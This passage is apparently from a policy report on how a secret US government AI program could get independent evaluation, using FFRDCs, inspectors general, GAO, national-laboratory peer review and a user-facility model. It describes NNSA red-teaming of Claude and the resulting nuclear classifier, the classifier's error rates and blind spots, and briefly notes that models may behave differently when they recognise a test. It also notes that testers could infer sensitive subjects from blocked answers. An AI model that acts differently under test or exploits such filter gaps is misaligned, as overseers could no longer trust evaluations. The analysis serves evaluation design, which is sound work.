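The cuts at DOT&E show that a sponsor can stop a contractor's work. The contractor whose work stopped in 2025 was also an FFRDC, as GAO notes, and it belongs to the same institute as one of the centers on Liu's list. The Federation of American Scientists' earlier proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, praised the long partnership between an FFRDC and its sponsor because it "ensures alignment with government priorities". Such alignment is useful in a research partner but can be a problem when the FFRDC is the evaluator.

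A secret program could still use federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) if their sponsor were a department that neither built the model nor planned to use it. The program could guarantee the centers several years of funding and send each report to Congress and the sponsor at the same time. Competition between centers might also help, as it does between rival weapons laboratories.

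### Inspectors general, boards and Congress

An inspector general investigates an agency from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general choose most of their own subjects, which gives them an advantage over contractors. However, the defense secretary can stop some inquiries by his department's inspector general on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the eight who had sued.

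Funding is another weak point. The inspector general who reported that the safety board lacked a quorum also serves the NRC, and FedScoop reports that the White House proposed cutting the inspector general's funding by 24.2% for fiscal year 2027. Nothing suggests that the proposed cut is connected to the report, but an inspector general can't ignore that the White House proposes the office's budget.

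A board created by law, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would have its own staff and a duty to publish, but its members may be easier to remove than Congress intends. Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress can't stop the president from firing members of the National Labor Relations Board without cause. The Supreme Court had also heard a case that could affect independent agencies in general. The appeals court's reasoning depended on how much executive power the members had. If that reasoning holds, giving an AI safety board the power to stop a training run could make its members easier to fire than those of a board that only gives advice.

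Cleared staff who work for Congress are the most independent of the program. GAO is the best example. The president can't dismiss its head, and it usually publishes what it finds. But its report on DOT&E came out 13 months after the cuts. At the recent pace, the lead among AI models would have changed about eight times in that period. Congress would also need more people who understand frontier models, since it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

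Congressional investigators may also have to work on the program's computers. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee studied the CIA's detention program on a network that the CIA had set up for them. In 2014 the CIA's own inspector general confirmed that agency employees had improperly searched the committee's part of that network.

| | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can remove or disable it | Who gets the report |
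|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC under Liu's proposal | Defense Department | The agencies that write the benchmark | The sponsor, by ending the work | The sponsor, then the NSA director |
| Inspector general | Congress, after a White House request | Mostly the inspector general | The president | The agency head and Congress |
| Board like the DNFSB | Congress, after a White House request | The board, within the law | The president, at least by leaving seats empty | The Energy Secretary, Congress and usually the public |
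| GAO | Congress | Congress and GAO | Congress | Congress and usually the public |

None of these arrangements does much to reduce the influence of evaluators' job prospects or their wish to see the program succeed. A secret program would do best to combine them. For example, an FFRDC could do the daily testing, a board could have the right to read everything the FFRDC writes, and GAO could check every year that neither has lost staff or access.

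### Dependence outside a secret program

Supporters of cleared testing can fairly reply that evaluators of public models aren't independent either. METR had future invitations in mind when it drafted its report on OpenAI's agents, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A government scientist with a permanent job may well feel freer to criticize a model than a small nonprofit that needs the developer's goodwill.

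Public evaluators depend on many different people, though. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, the academics who discovered emergent misalignment paid to use OpenAI's service, and a customer who posts a model's strange reply has no obligation to the developer.

Suppose five evaluators know about a fault, and each has a 40% chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep quiet is about 1% (0.4^5). If they all fear the same official, and that fear determines whether they all speak up or all keep quiet, the chance is 40%. Several sponsors with different interests would therefore protect a secret program better than one sponsor with excellent rules.

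Another reply is that people who share a mission want their equipment to work. A soldier has a stronger reason than an auditor to find out whether his rifle jams, and an intelligence analyst who relies on a secret model will care when it gets a fact wrong. This is a good argument for letting the program's users test the model and report directly to the evaluators.

Sharing the program's mission is most likely to motivate evaluators to find faults that hurt the user. The Energy Department wanted its plants to produce reliable warheads, but it also tried to exclude plant workers from the safety board's remit. An official who enjoys a flattering model may never complain about it. A team that asks an AI agent to break into one foreign network may be pleased with the result and never check whether the agent also broke into a hospital's network.

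## National laboratory staff as evaluators

Some of the people best placed to test a secret model work at the national laboratories and already have clearances. Three of these laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Contractors run all three for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons. The laboratories' scientists have criticized one another's secret work for decades.

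### What the laboratories offer

A weapons designer at Livermore who asks a model for the dimensions of a warhead component might know at once whether the answer is right. Members of the public can't see Restricted Data, so having more of them test the model would hardly help in checking such answers.

The laboratories also have computers that can hold classified information. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that in January 2025 OpenAI promised about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its latest models and planned to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon Web Services, for Restricted Data classified up to Secret. According to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*, the service will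 connect the laboratories with the plants that make weapons. Evaluators at several sites could use such a network to test a single copy of a model without sending its weights to each site. A program that classified its model as Top Secret would need a different network.

### How the NNSA and Anthropic built a nuclear filter

The NNSA started testing Claude in April 2024. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA specialists tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in such an environment.

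The NNSA couldn't simply send Anthropic a list of Claude's dangerous answers. Confirming that a particular answer was correct could itself give away a secret. Anthropic, for its part, had to protect its customers' privacy, so it couldn't hand over their conversations for the NNSA to sort. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they worked around both restrictions:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year.
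2. They drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon, as opposed to nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that checks conversations as they happen.
4. Starting from examples the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated artificial prompts and ran the classifier on them. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

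The NNSA could tell Anthropic what a suspicious conversation looks like without telling it how a bomb works. In a secret program, a team with access to every compartment could warn the other teams in a similar way.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was tested on more than 300 prompts. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

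These percentages also show roughly how many prompts were benign. If h is the share of prompts that were concerning, then 0.052 × h = 0.038, because all the errors were concerning prompts that the classifier missed. That makes h about 0.73. A set of 300 would then contain about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 80 benign ones.

A perfect score on 80 benign conversations doesn't prove that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would have a 45% chance of getting through 80 without a mistake (0.99^80). If 10 out of every 10,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects were concerning, that classifier would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 100 benign ones.

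When events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations about the news. Anthropic found that a second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fair test of whether it worked outside the laboratory, though Anthropic's staff may not ask the same questions as a real bomb-maker.

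Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to both train and test its classifier. Anthropic also adjusted the classifier after seeing the NNSA's feedback, so the published scores, which it called preliminary, may be somewhat too high. It was running the classifier on only part of Claude's traffic, and its announcement gave no detection or false-alarm rate for real conversations.

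The announcement also left out how many people had tested Claude, what they had asked, and whether any version had ever given them dangerous information. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers Anthropic's promise security theater. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets in training, the classifier has nothing to protect. Even then, a model might help a bomb-maker by combining scattered public facts or correcting his calculations. The NNSA's results would probably show whether Khlaaf or Anthropic is closer to the truth, but outsiders can't see them.

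The partnership also depended on the government and Anthropic staying on good terms. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Salem pointed out that the order could affect the nuclear work (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026), but it is unclear what happened to the partnership afterward. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA lost access to Mythos during the dispute. A secret program would own its model, so a dispute with a supplier wouldn't cut off its testers' access.

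### Tests of other companies' models

The laboratories have published few results on other developers' models. Engadget reports that a division of Los Alamos was studying how scientists could safely use models such as GPT-4o in biological research, but gives no findings. Under the agreement with the laboratories, OpenAI's cleared researchers would review some of the uses and advise on safety, so the developer was also checking the laboratories. Laboratory specialists may see other unreleased models through the TRAINS Taskforce, but its reports are not public.

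Livermore has also helped build the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which the Energy Department announced in 2026. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes how power companies, grid operators and researchers can upload a model, attack it in standard ways, and measure how easily they can manipulate it or make it leak information. Users can compare models because each one faces the same attacks. The announcement included no scores for any named frontier model.

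Outsiders have published more about chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI, a private company, developed it with CAISSI and tested about 30 frontier models. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous.

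Scale limited who could see the questions but could still publish the scores. The laboratories could do the same with many of their tests. Laboratory staff would be hardest to replace where even the correct answer is secret, which is more often true of nuclear weapons than of chemistry.

### Weapons that nobody can test

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons underground in 1992. Until then, a test could show designers that they had overlooked something. Afterward, they could no longer fully test their weapons, so they began to criticize one another's work more systematically to find mistakes. A secret AI program would face a similar problem because it couldn't see what happens when the public uses its model.

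Los Alamos and Livermore both design the part of a weapon that produces the nuclear explosion, while Sandia designs most of the rest. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains that the two design laboratories simulate explosions with different computer programs and assumptions, for example about how plutonium behaves under pressure. Both laboratories trust their results more when they agree, and the scientists have to find out why when they don't. One long disagreement about plutonium ended after the laboratories compared how well their approaches fit the data.

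In 1996 and 1997, two separate teams examined the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, in great depth. The laboratories later chose a less cumbersome method: since 2008, each laboratory director has been able to ask the other design laboratory for an independent assessment of the weapons in their care. The director chooses the issues, but the visiting team uses its own models and reports directly to the director.

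*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how four teams from Livermore examine the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. The teams show preliminary results to Los Alamos staff in April, brief the Los Alamos director in August and send written reports in December. The *LLNL 2020 Performance Evaluation Report* (2020), NNSA's appraisal of the contractor that runs Livermore, confirms that the teams delivered everything due that year.

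Each laboratory also has a weapons red team, which mainly challenges the laboratory's arguments, unlike a red team that attacks computer systems. Congress required these teams in the defense law for fiscal year 2003. Their members come from all three laboratories, and they challenge the annual reports on whether each weapon is still safe and reliable. At Los Alamos, the director appoints the team in February and gets its report in August.

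GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) found that red team members could interview employees without telling management first. Some members had retired from the laboratories, which officials thought made them more independent. But the teams had no budget of their own and couldn't run experiments or collect data. A red team could notice that a conclusion didn't follow from the evidence, but it would have trouble finding a fault that didn't appear in the laboratory's records. The assessment teams from the rival laboratory can at least run their own simulations.

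Each director summarizes the criticisms in a letter about the weapons. The energy and defense secretaries can add comments, but they must send the letter unaltered to the president, who passes it to Congress. The head of Strategic Command, who would have to use the weapons in a war, sends a separate assessment. A panel of mostly retired experts advises him and points out where it disagrees with the laboratories.

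This gives critics a narrow legal route to the president. The law requires only a summary of the red team's findings, and the director of the laboratory the red team criticized writes it. According to GAO, Los Alamos shared its red team's findings only with the director and senior weapons managers, while the other two laboratories shared theirs more widely with staff.

### What the National Academies found

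A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined these reviews and in 2015 judged them "healthy and robust". Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science a year, and about half involved only its own staff. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly a quarter included someone from outside the weapons complex, such as an academic or a British weapons scientist.

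Some of the best examples came from these outsiders. Sandia's staff made a mathematical error in their work on a safety signal for a weapon's arming and firing system, and in-house reviewers missed it. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had never worked on weapons systems, found the error, and the Air Force made changes to deal with the problem. In another case, someone who knew nuclear fuel but had no weapons experience suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it.

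Because the laboratories chose these examples themselves, the examples don't show how often an outsider finds something useful. But they suggest that a secret AI program shouldn't recruit only people who already know how its model works.

The committee also found weaknesses. Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance for most of their reviews, including on what to do with the findings. Sandia used fewer outsiders than its own new rules called for. The Air Force and Navy sometimes declined to make the changes reviewers recommended, perhaps because of the cost. In one case the production team didn't fully fix a deteriorating part, and a more rigorous review might have persuaded it to spend the money.

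Some observers worried that the two design laboratories were becoming too similar, as staff moved between them and officials encouraged them to share computer programs. Sharing saves work, but the same mistake could then affect both laboratories' results. The committee advised the laboratories to keep using different methods. But both check their programs against the same past test explosions, so they could still both be wrong about something those tests never revealed.

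It is hard to know how many faults the reviews have missed, because the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. The committee relied on its members' long experience with weapons and on what laboratory staff told it, and it didn't consider peer review a substitute for testing. Its praise for the reviews is good evidence that they improve the work, but much weaker evidence that they find nearly every fault.

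### Whether an AI project could copy this

A single AI project might have only one design team. If the government combined the leading companies in a joint venture, as Aschenbrenner thinks possible, the people best able to criticize a rival's model would become colleagues of those who built it. The project could keep two teams training separate models, but splitting the computing power equally would leave each with half. Leaders who believed they were in a race with China would probably object to that split.

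Two teams might not review each other fairly either. The committee described a competition in which Los Alamos and Livermore each proposed a replacement warhead and criticized the other's design in front of Pentagon and NNSA officials. They found real improvements, but criticizing each other so openly left lasting resentment. Ordinary assessments between the laboratories work better partly because no funding depends on them. Two AI teams competing for the same chips would have good reason to exaggerate each other's faults or, if they feared retaliation, to keep quiet about them.

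A cheaper version would have two teams, perhaps at Livermore and Los Alamos, evaluate the same model with different tools. That would help catch mistakes in the tests. It would be less useful for finding faults that only another developer would suspect, because neither team would have trained a frontier model.

The weapons scientists also have records of more than a thousand American nuclear tests. They use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each factor a weapon's performance depends on, they estimate how far it is from the point of failure (the margin) and how wrong that estimate could be (the uncertainty). The margin should be comfortably larger than the uncertainty.

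AI evaluators could use the same method for some faults. Suppose a filter has to block at least 95% of dangerous requests, and tests show that it blocks 98%, give or take one percentage point. The margin is three points and the uncertainty is one, so the filter passes. The method is harder to apply to a fault like flattery, because nobody has agreed on how much counts as failure. The uncertainty is also hard to estimate if the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

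AI evaluators have one big advantage over weapons designers because they can run the whole system. They can ask a model ten thousand questions in an afternoon, then change one word and ask them all again. In this respect their work is more like Sandia's, because Sandia can test many of its parts. But evaluators can't easily reproduce a year of use by people with real problems, and no archive of old conversations could fully replace that for a new model.

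Weapons also change slowly. GAO counted nine types in the stockpile in 2007, most of which engineers had known for decades, and each annual assessment took about 14 months. AI models change so quickly that a visiting team that spent 14 months on one might finish its report after people had stopped using it.

The NNSA's work with Anthropic suggests that laboratory scientists may do best with slow work on tests and filters that remain useful after a model is replaced, while a smaller team examines each new version. The NNSA began with Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic had released several newer models by the time it announced the classifier 16 months later. The classifier was still useful because it checks conversations for signs of danger, and those signs don't depend much on which model is answering.

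### What weapons scientists might miss

A nuclear physicist can recognize a dangerous answer about a warhead, but this doesn't make her good at noticing that a model has encouraged a lonely person to stop seeing his friends. A biologist can't use her knowledge of viruses to determine whether a model is hiding its aims. The laboratories employ AI researchers who could study such questions, but they would do much the same work as researchers elsewhere, without the advantage their colleagues have from secret knowledge of weapons.

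The NNSA's test with Anthropic had a fairly clear standard, because an expert could read a prompt and decide whether it was about developing a nuclear weapon. Honesty is harder to label this way. A model that calls an engineer's design sound may be right, mistaken or just telling him what he wants to hear, and the reply could be identical in all three cases. Testers would have to examine many conversations, or the model's internals, to distinguish these cases.

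Laboratory staff could still provide useful evidence as ordinary users. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that Claude was available across Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. An engineer could give the model a wrong figure from her field and see whether it corrects her. Thousands of such users could stand in for some of the excluded public, although most would be well-educated Americans using the model for technical work.

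But an institution that uses a model every day may not want to lose access to it. The laboratories also have a large part in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and the NNSA's classified cloud will host some of that work. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, NNSA head Brandon Williams jokes that his job is "to run the dark side of that" and insists that the government has to keep pace with industry.

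Suppose Livermore's evaluators find a fault that would take three months to fix, but its weapons designers need the model within two. The director would have to decide whether to wait for the fix, and the agency that appraises his laboratory's work wants it to adopt AI faster. He might well make the right choice, but the evaluators would be in a stronger position at a laboratory that didn't depend on the model.

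## Running a secret model like a laboratory user facility

Outside researchers could share the testing with laboratory staff. The Energy Department already lets thousands of outside scientists use its most expensive machines without hiring them and, for open research, without giving them clearances. A secret program could similarly keep its model's weights on its own computers and let visitors test the model with their own questions.

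### How outsiders get time on a government machine

The DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a user facility as one that is open to all interested users regardless of nationality or employer and allocates time by the merit of the proposed work. The office's 27 user facilities serve nearly 39,000 users a year, according to its *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*.

Suppose a chemist wants to watch the inside of a battery as it charges. She answers a call for proposals from an X-ray facility, and other scientists review her plan. If they rate it highly enough, she gets a few days on the machine. She signs a user agreement, tells the staff enough about the experiment for them to check that it is safe, and takes safety training. At Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, she can work with or without the laboratory's own researchers, according to its *Differences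 between non-proprietary and proprietary research*.

A researcher who intends to publish her results pays nothing to use a Department of Energy user facility. A company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost and, with limited exceptions, keeps its data and the rights to its inventions (Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories*).

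Neither deal suits someone testing a secret model. She can't promise to publish, because officials may not let her, and she isn't keeping the results for her own benefit. The program needs the results more than she does, so it should probably pay her.

Foreign scientists can use these facilities, but they need extra checks. The Energy Department keeps a list of sensitive countries. According to Berkeley Lab's *Site Access for Foreign National Visitors*, the laboratory must tell the department about every foreign visitor, but visitors from unlisted countries don't need the department's approval. Berkeley Lab still recommends submitting every foreigner's request 60 days ahead. Berkeley Lab lets users from some listed countries start before their reviews are complete.

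Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory usually approves visits by US citizens within 24 hours, while noncitizens may wait up to eight weeks. An initial Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, more than four times as long as an eight-week wait.

Many facilities avoid the problem of secrecy by refusing secret work, but a facility for a secret model couldn't do that. NERSC, the Energy Department's supercomputing center at Berkeley, bars classified information and proprietary results. The University of Rochester's Laboratory for Laser Energetics accepts no classified proposals in its open research program.

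### One laser for warheads and stars

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore is a closer match. It aims 192 laser beams at a tiny target to create temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion or a star. The NNSA built it mainly to help maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions, but also runs it as an international user facility.

On October 1, 2025, scientists used the National Ignition Facility to expose samples of weapons-grade plutonium to intense radiation, partly to assess whether a new warhead would survive an enemy's defenses or a nearby nuclear blast (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) lists eight open-science projects for 2026 on the same machine, including studies of white dwarf stars and of the matter that swirls around black holes. People at universities lead six of the projects,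 and Livermore scientists lead the other two.

Outsiders doing open science get about 5% of the shots (laser firings) at the National Ignition Facility (NIF). *NIF User Group Meeting and Discussion* (Gatu Johnson, 2026) puts their share at nominally 18 shots a year, and the facility averaged 337 a year from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025). They will get 16 shots in fiscal year 2027, because all programs are losing about a tenth of their shots over four years while the facility replaces worn equipment. Sandia's Z machine, which does similar work with electrical pulses, has set aside around 10% of its shots for open science (*User Facilities Summary*).

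The open-science users also don't get the laser at its most powerful, in ignition shots, where the target releases more energy than the laser delivers. Gatu Johnson, an MIT physicist who chairs the users' committee, told users that direct access to such shots was "highly unlikely" over the next few years. They could look for chances to add their own experiments to somebody else's shot.

National Ignition Facility's *Key Individuals, Committees, and Programs* describes how the facility allocates time on its laser. The facility's director appoints a review panel for each of the four programs that share the laser. The open-science panel judges scientific merit, while the others also consider whether a team will achieve what its program needs. The facility's director uses the panels' advice to draft a plan for the year, and Livermore's director sends the final version to the NNSA.

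Staff at the National Ignition Facility know before each shot whether it is classified. For a classified shot, they switch the instruments to a classified computer network. This is routine for several instruments, but a few can't take classified data at all. The facility can't take classified pictures of a target, so even in a classified experiment the target's appearance has to be unclassified (National Ignition Facility's *Classified Operations*). Visitors need training, and areas such as the control room require additional access.

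The users also have an elected committee that can complain in public. It publishes its requests each year, and the facility reports on its progress the following year. In 2026 the committee asked for better information for new users and for the limits on optics damage to be applied case by case, so that they ruled out less science. A secret AI program could let its testers do the same for complaints about working conditions, such as slow reviews or missing records, without revealing anything about the model.

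### Confidential records in a locked room

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers show how a government can let outsiders use confidential material without full security clearances. The centers are more than 30 secure rooms, mostly at universities and Federal Reserve Banks, where approved researchers can study individual survey answers, business records and other data that agencies can't publish.

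An economist studying why some small firms survive a recession applies for restricted data through a website that the federal statistical agencies share. She lists the data she needs and explains why published figures aren't enough. For much of the Census Bureau's data, she also has to show that her work will benefit the bureau.

If the agencies approve the project, investigators take the researcher's fingerprints and check her background. She then swears to protect the data for life and receives "special sworn status", which makes her liable to the same penalties as a Census employee, up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Noncitizens can qualify if they have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. Researchers commonly need to allow about six months, or longer if several agencies own the data.

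In the room, the researcher works at a terminal while the records stay on a government server. She can't copy them. When she wants to take out a table of results, staff check whether anyone could use it to identify a person or company. They might withhold the average income of a county's only three dentists. An embarrassing conclusion isn't a reason to withhold a table.

A six-month wait isn't much shorter than the wait for a clearance. The main advantage for a secret AI program would be a larger pool of people, because noncitizens made up half of the potential evaluators in the earlier middle estimate. These rules also don't require researchers to give up their jobs or stop publishing.

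### A test facility for a secret model

A linguist from India has lived in Chicago for six years and studies how AI models give medical advice in Tamil. She can't get a regular clearance, but under rules like those of the statistical centers, a secret program could admit her to a monitored room and let her talk to its model.

The program could run two levels of access, one for people like her and another for cleared testers.

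| | Visiting tester | Cleared tester |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Anyone who passes a lighter background check, including many noncitizens | People with a clearance and admission to the compartment |
| What they may use | The model with its safeguards, on most everyday subjects | Also the version without safeguards, the internals and the training records |
| Who checks the answers | A filter, before the tester sees them | Nobody, within the tester's assigned area |
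| What may leave the room | Counts, notes and short excerpts, after review | An unclassified summary, after a stricter review |
| Likely wait to get in | About six months | Eight months or more |

The linguist asks the model about a child's fever in formal Tamil, then in the mixture of Tamil and English that many families speak. The model gives the wrong dose in the second case. To find out how often this happens, she writes a script that asks the question a thousand times and counts the wrong answers. Only the count has to leave the room, so a reviewer can approve it in minutes. The full conversations stay on the server, where a cleared colleague can repeat the test.

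Limiting output to counts and short excerpts also makes distillation much harder, because a spy would have to memorize a very large number of answers or write them down under supervision.

Such a facility could admit far more people than a team of 40. With 100 terminals open 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, it would offer 200,000 hours a year. At 100 hours each, 2,000 people could use it annually, as many as the imaginary public in the earlier example. They would probably be less varied than that public, because they would all have to pass a check, live near one of the rooms or travel there, and find time during office hours.

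They would also behave differently from ordinary users. Someone thinking of leaving her husband may tell a chatbot, but she is unlikely to do so at a government terminal that records every word. Testers could invent such conversations, and actors might do it well, but none of them would be planning to act on the model's advice. The facility would therefore be better at finding wrong doses than the kind of flattery that OpenAI missed.

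### When the answer itself is secret

An economist in a data center can look at every record in her project, and the staff only have to check what she takes out. The linguist can't unlearn a secret answer once she has read it, so the filter has to stop it before it reaches her screen.

The National Ignition Facility can switch networks before a secret shot, but nobody can be sure in advance which of a model's answers will be secret. A question about fertilizer may lead to an answer about explosives. Information about nuclear weapon design can be Restricted Data whoever produces it, even if a model put it together from public sources.

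For other subjects, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it, and only if officials expect disclosure to damage national security. Everything a government model writes would easily meet the first condition, so the program would need a written guide to which answers could damage national security if disclosed. Without one, cautious officials might treat every answer as secret.

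Two cleared reviewers could almost keep up with the answers the filter stops, by a rough calculation. If each tester gets 25 answers an hour, the 100 terminals produce 100,000 answers in a 40-hour week. If the filter stops 1% of them and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews take 83 hours. This is affordable as long as large automated tests return only counts, since one script could produce another 100,000 answers overnight.

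The answers the filter misses are more worrying. If ten of the 100,000 answers are secret and the filter catches 94.8% of them, the rate Anthropic's nuclear classifier achieved on test prompts, it misses about 26 a year. Most might be trivial, but officials who fear even one serious leak would have good reason to make the filter stricter, which would also hide more harmless answers from the testers.

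The filter would also hide some of the most important faults. If a model interrupts a conversation about grief to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester sees only a blank screen. The program should tell her that the filter blocked an answer and send the whole conversation to someone allowed to read it. Even then, a patient tester could learn which subjects are sensitive by noting which answers are blocked.

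Publication would raise similar difficulties. The Energy Department's intelligence office already reviews what its people write about their work, and the department's *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process* gives no fixed deadline because the time depends partly on the office's workload. Official information can also remain classified after it appears in public, so a tester might be unable to quote the model's output even if it repeats something from a newspaper.

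The statistical centers have a better rule, which is to check only for protected information. A secret program could give reviewers 30 days to mark the specific words they consider secret, then let the tester publish the rest. Someone outside the program would need to settle disputes. Any fair rule would keep some results secret, such as how well the model breaks into military networks, but probably not the linguist's finding about fevers.

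### Questions that nobody can put in a proposal

The National Ignition Facility's *2024 NIF Full Proposal Instructions* (2024) requires a team that wants to use the facility to describe its method, the number of laser beams, the pulse shape, the instruments, the targets and the number of days it needs. This makes sense for a machine that fires about once a day, since a badly planned shot wastes a rare opportunity.

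Awarding access through competing research proposals makes much less sense for a model that can answer thousands of questions an hour than for a laboratory instrument. A plan to chat with the model for a month and look for odd behavior would probably lose to one with a clear hypothesis, but Betley and colleagues could hardly have proposed to study emergent misalignment before they came across it.

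The program could deal with this by giving people blocks of time and letting them choose their questions later. Supercomputing centers already award time in bulk. In 2026, NERSC offered AI projects up to 10,000 hours each on four-processor computing nodes. Applicants still had to explain their plans, but a testing facility could drop that requirement for small awards, since a bad question wastes only a few seconds.

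A model facility could also keep some time in reserve for unexpected findings. Staff at the National Ignition Facility used a shot from the director's reserve to help develop an instrument users had asked for, which measures how X-rays change during a shot. A tester who noticed something strange in a model could use reserved time to follow it up the next day, without writing a new proposal or asking whether it fell within her project.

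Annual planning would be a serious problem. Since fiscal year 2023, the National Ignition Facility has scheduled its shots a full year at a time, though it can change the schedule later. The leading frontier model would typically change about seven times in a year. A secret program would do better to approve people once and let them test each new version as it appeared than to tie them to an approved project, as the Census Bureau does with researchers.

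Adding outsiders' experiments to the government's own runs might work better for models than it does for lasers. Whenever government staff ran their own tests, they could include a few hundred questions from outsiders at almost no cost. The outsiders could send their questions from home and would need to see only the scores, not the answers, so people who can't travel to a secure room could take part.

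### Letting the host choose its critics

The physicists who visit Livermore want to learn about stars. Both they and the laboratory want the laser to work, so the laboratory has good reason to listen when they complain about its instruments. Visitors to a model facility, by contrast, would be looking for faults in the host's own model, and finding a serious one could delay the project or get its director fired.

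This makes the usual way of selecting proposals risky. The director of the National Ignition Facility appoints the panels that judge proposals, and nobody seems alarmed by that. If the head of a secret AI program appointed the equivalent panel, it could reject a proposal because it was weak or because it was likely to succeed, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

An outside body such as the National Academies could choose the panel instead. The panel could also judge only whether applicants are competent and leave the final choice to a lottery. If 300 qualified people apply for 100 places, each has a one-in-three chance. If five of them want to investigate the same awkward question, the chance that at least one gets in is about 87% (1 − (2/3)^5). To keep that question out, the panel would have to declare all five unqualified, and other scientists would probably notice.

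Publishing short descriptions of the accepted and rejected proposals would help people check how proposals were selected. The National Ignition Facility's users have asked for something similar, a public list of accepted projects with abstracts and the names of the staff who support them. A secret program could leave out the few titles that would reveal secret information.

The host would also control the computing power, and would be tempted to take some of the testers' share when a training run fell behind schedule. Open science had about 8% of the National Ignition Facility's time in 2015 (Herrmann 2015) and has about 5% of its shots now. Time and shots aren't quite the same measure, and nothing suggests that the laboratory wanted to get rid of its outside users, but a small share can shrink without anyone deciding to end the program. Congress could set a minimum share in law.

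### Existing proposals and the Genesis Mission

Researchers have proposed parts of this arrangement for commercial models. In 2022, AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane used the term "structured access" for letting people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them its weights. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager suggested in 2023 that companies offer researchers an interface with deeper access than customers get. Tlaie and Farrell take this idea further with "de facto white-box" access.

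The National Deep Inference Facility, which the National Science Foundation funds and Northeastern University leads, already operates like a laboratory user facility for open-weight models. Researchers write code that examines or changes a model's internal activity, and the facility runs it on shared computers. A secret program could use the same method, although its staff would have to check every piece of code for attempts to copy the weights. No one seems to have published a detailed proposal to open a classified frontier model to uncleared visitors.

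The Genesis Mission is the government project that could most easily try running a secret model this way. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and told the Energy Department to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Much of the data comes from the laboratories' user facilities. The department's Office of Science describes its X-ray, neutron and nanoscience facilities as an "unmatched source of data for AI model training" under the mission.

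Outsiders can take part in the mission. The order mentions partnerships with user facilities and requires the department to vet anyone who wants to use the mission's data, models or computers. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including several of the companies that build frontier models. But the order admits outsiders to help the mission produce scientific results. It doesn't set up a way for outside testers to look for faults in the models, or give them a right to publish what they find.

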